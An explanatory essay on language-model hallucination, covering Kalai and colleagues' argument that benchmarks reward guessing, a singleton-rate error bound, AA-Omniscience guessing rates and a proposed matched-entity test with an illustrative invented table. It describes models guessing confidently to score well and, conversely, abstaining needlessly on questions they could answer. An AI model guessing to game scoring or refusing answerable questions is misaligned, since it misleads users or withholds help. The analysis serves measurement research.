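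Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question, as a confidence target with a matching penalty for mistakes. The model can adapt to whatever threshold the question gives, so people do not have to agree on how harmful mistakes are. Kalai and colleagues want to add such rules to benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if the main tests still reward guessing.

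With no penalty, the safeguard also slightly improved the scores in the later paper, for example from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5. But the safeguard was slightly different here. Because the rule was now never to abstain, the researchers had the models pick the better of their two answers instead.

One stronger objection to the proposal is that users rarely give a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversations. Moon's small models barely responded to stated thresholds even in tests. Another is that the argument establishes what benchmarks reward, but not how strongly they influence how companies train their models. Wei and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because abstention disappeared when they changed the reward to a binary one.

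OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that greater accuracy will not eliminate the problem of guessing, because some questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size or ability to search. A plausible example is the founding date of a village club whose records burned down.

### Facts that appear once in training

Scoring explains why models guess when they lack a fact. Kalai and colleagues also explain why learning to predict text produces false statements even if the training text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

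Their argument begins by turning a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 / |E|. They test it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

share of errors the model generates ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ,

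where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays that never appeared in training, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier then does little better than chance, with an error rate near 0.5, and most of the dates that the model generates must be wrong.

To estimate how often this happens, they use facts that appear exactly once. If a training sample has N examples and S of them are the only one to answer their question, the singleton rate is S / N. By an old result of Alan Turing's, this rate estimates the probability that the next example will be about something new. If 20 of every 100 birthdays in a sample belong to people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 of the next 100 will belong to people whose birthday has not appeared at all. A model that imitates the text will supply dates for such people too. With probability of at least 99 per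 cent,

error rate ≥ S / N − 2 / m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays.

In the paper's short version, a singleton rate of 20 per cent means an error rate of at least 20 per cent, which is an approximation for very large samples. If δ is 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only about 8 per cent with a million examples and 18 per cent with 100 million. The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many others were missing from the training data, and the model may reproduce the once-seen facts correctly.

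The bound applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Later training can make δ large, and then the bound guarantees nothing. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, so the bound does not make invented answers inevitable in a chatbot.

The singleton-rate argument also assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This is a reasonable assumption for birthdays but not for nationality, which a model can guess better than chance from a surname. Models also often invent references to books and papers, even though these usually appear many times in the training text and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles.

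*Innovation* (2026) points to a weakness in the 2024 framework on which this work builds. The framework does not define truth separately from the source of the training text. By its definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia. A true sentence about the journalist Peter Blackburn would count as an error if Wikipedia lacked it, as it would under Reiter's closed-world assumption. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors without reference to what the training text included.

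### AA-Omniscience

One widely followed test, AA-Omniscience, does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Much like Kalai and colleagues, the firm argued that without a penalty, models and the companies training them have an incentive to attempt every question. At launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in the firm's main ranking of models, so guessing also affects a model's overall position.

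The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for abstaining, and Artificial Analysis defines 0 as equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is consistent with subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, as in TruthRL's default measure. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is a rate of guessing among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If W is the number of wrong answers and U the number of abstentions, it is essentially

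guessing rate = W / (W + U).

The figures for GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning setting | Month in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | October | 50% |
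| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | October | 4% |

The settings control how much a model reasons before answering. "Max" and "high" are the companies' own labels, so they don't stand for equal amounts of reasoning. "High" was the highest setting available for Argon, though, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59 per cent is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, not of all questions, and only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy. If a model gets 60 per cent of the questions right and guesses on 59 per cent of the others, 24 per cent of its replies to all questions are wrong. With the same guessing rate and an accuracy of 20 per cent, 47 per cent would be wrong. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because it includes only those that the model did not answer correctly.

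A model can have a high guessing rate and still do well overall. Artificial Analysis's September 2026 leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, an accuracy of 67 per cent and a main score of 43. If the main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24 per cent of questions wrongly, a guessing rate of roughly 73 per cent. Similarly, Carbon had the best main score in October, although Argon guessed less often.

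A model can also get a low guessing rate by abstaining too often. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1 per cent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A program that always abstained would have a rate of 0. Needless abstentions lower the rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and abstains on 20. Its guessing rate is 20 / 40, or 50 per cent. If it also abstains on 30 of the questions it had been getting right, the rate falls to 20 / 70, or 29 per cent, although the model has become less useful.

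A fall in the rate of guessing is stronger evidence that a model abstains correctly when accuracy does not fall too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed rather than abstained on 51 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. These figures cover many kinds of fact, so they don't separately measure how a model handles questions about unfamiliar people.

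### A test with matched entities

To measure that, we need to know which abstentions were needless. We can do this with common, rare and invented entities that are otherwise as similar as possible. Former members of a national parliament would be a good choice, because a parliament has a complete list of its members. The list supplies obscure real people, and it proves that an invented member is not on it. A test could then proceed as follows:

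1. Choose 100 well-known members, 100 obscure ones and 100 invented ones. Match the names for length, language and period, so that the spelling does not give the invented ones away.
2. Put the same question about each, such as the year in which the member was born. A year is harder to guess than a party.
3. Find out what the model can recall. Have it give its best guess eight times for each real member, and count the fact as known if at least five guesses are right.
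4. In new conversations, ask the question in ordinary words, with the same reasoning setting and no instruction about guessing.
5. Sort the replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and have people check a sample of the decisions.

Developers should invent new names for each round, because a published list can end up in the training text of later models. *PhantomBench* includes a program that generates new names, but not names of people. Developers can also check an automatic judge against human judgements, as *PhantomBench* did. Four people sorted 120 replies, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

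Some private people are on no list, so only they can check a model's answers about them. For this reason, Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, tested 29 models on his own life. This makes the answer key very reliable, but a test of one man can't give an error rate for obscure people in general.

Here are invented results for two models, each asked 300 questions. For simplicity, both can recall the birth years of all 100 common members and 40 of the rare ones. Abstaining is needless on these 140 questions and correct on the other 160.

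| Model and group | Right answers | Wrong answers | Correct abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common | 96 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, rare | 34 | 44 | 20 | 2 |
| A, invented | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| **A, all** | **130** | **87** | **80** | **3** |
| B, common | 55 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| B, rare | 5 | 6 | 55 | 34 |
| B, invented | 0 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| **B, all** | **60** | **12** | **150** | **78** |

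If we count correct abstentions as correct outputs, as in entity linking, both models have an accuracy of 70 per cent (210 of 300). But A guesses on half of the questions it can't answer, and B abstains on 56 per cent of those it can. A has the higher ordinary accuracy, at 43 per cent to B's 20 per cent, while B has the lower guessing rate, at 5 per cent to A's 51 per cent. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, A scores 43 and B scores 48. If each loses 3 points, A scores −131 and B scores 24.

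With 100 questions in a group, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points. About 1,070 questions would reduce it to 3 points. Developers who have trained the model to abstain on politicians should repeat the test with villages or companies, since good results on more politicians would not show that the training transfers to other kinds of entity.

These counts describe each model at a single threshold. A curve of accuracy against coverage shows how it would do at other thresholds. To draw it, we rank a model's answers by confidence, start with the most confident, and calculate the share that are right as we add the rest. If a model gives no confidence score, we can put several confidence targets in the prompt and plot one point for each, provided the targets change how often it abstains.

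A currently answers 72 per cent of the questions and gets 60 per cent of those right. B answers 24 per cent and gets 83 per cent of those right. Suppose we keep only A's 72 most confident answers, the same number that B gives. If 68 of them are right, A has the better confidence score and mainly needs a stricter threshold. If only 54 are right, a stricter threshold would still leave A with more errors than B at the same coverage, and A would need a better way of telling which birth years it knows.
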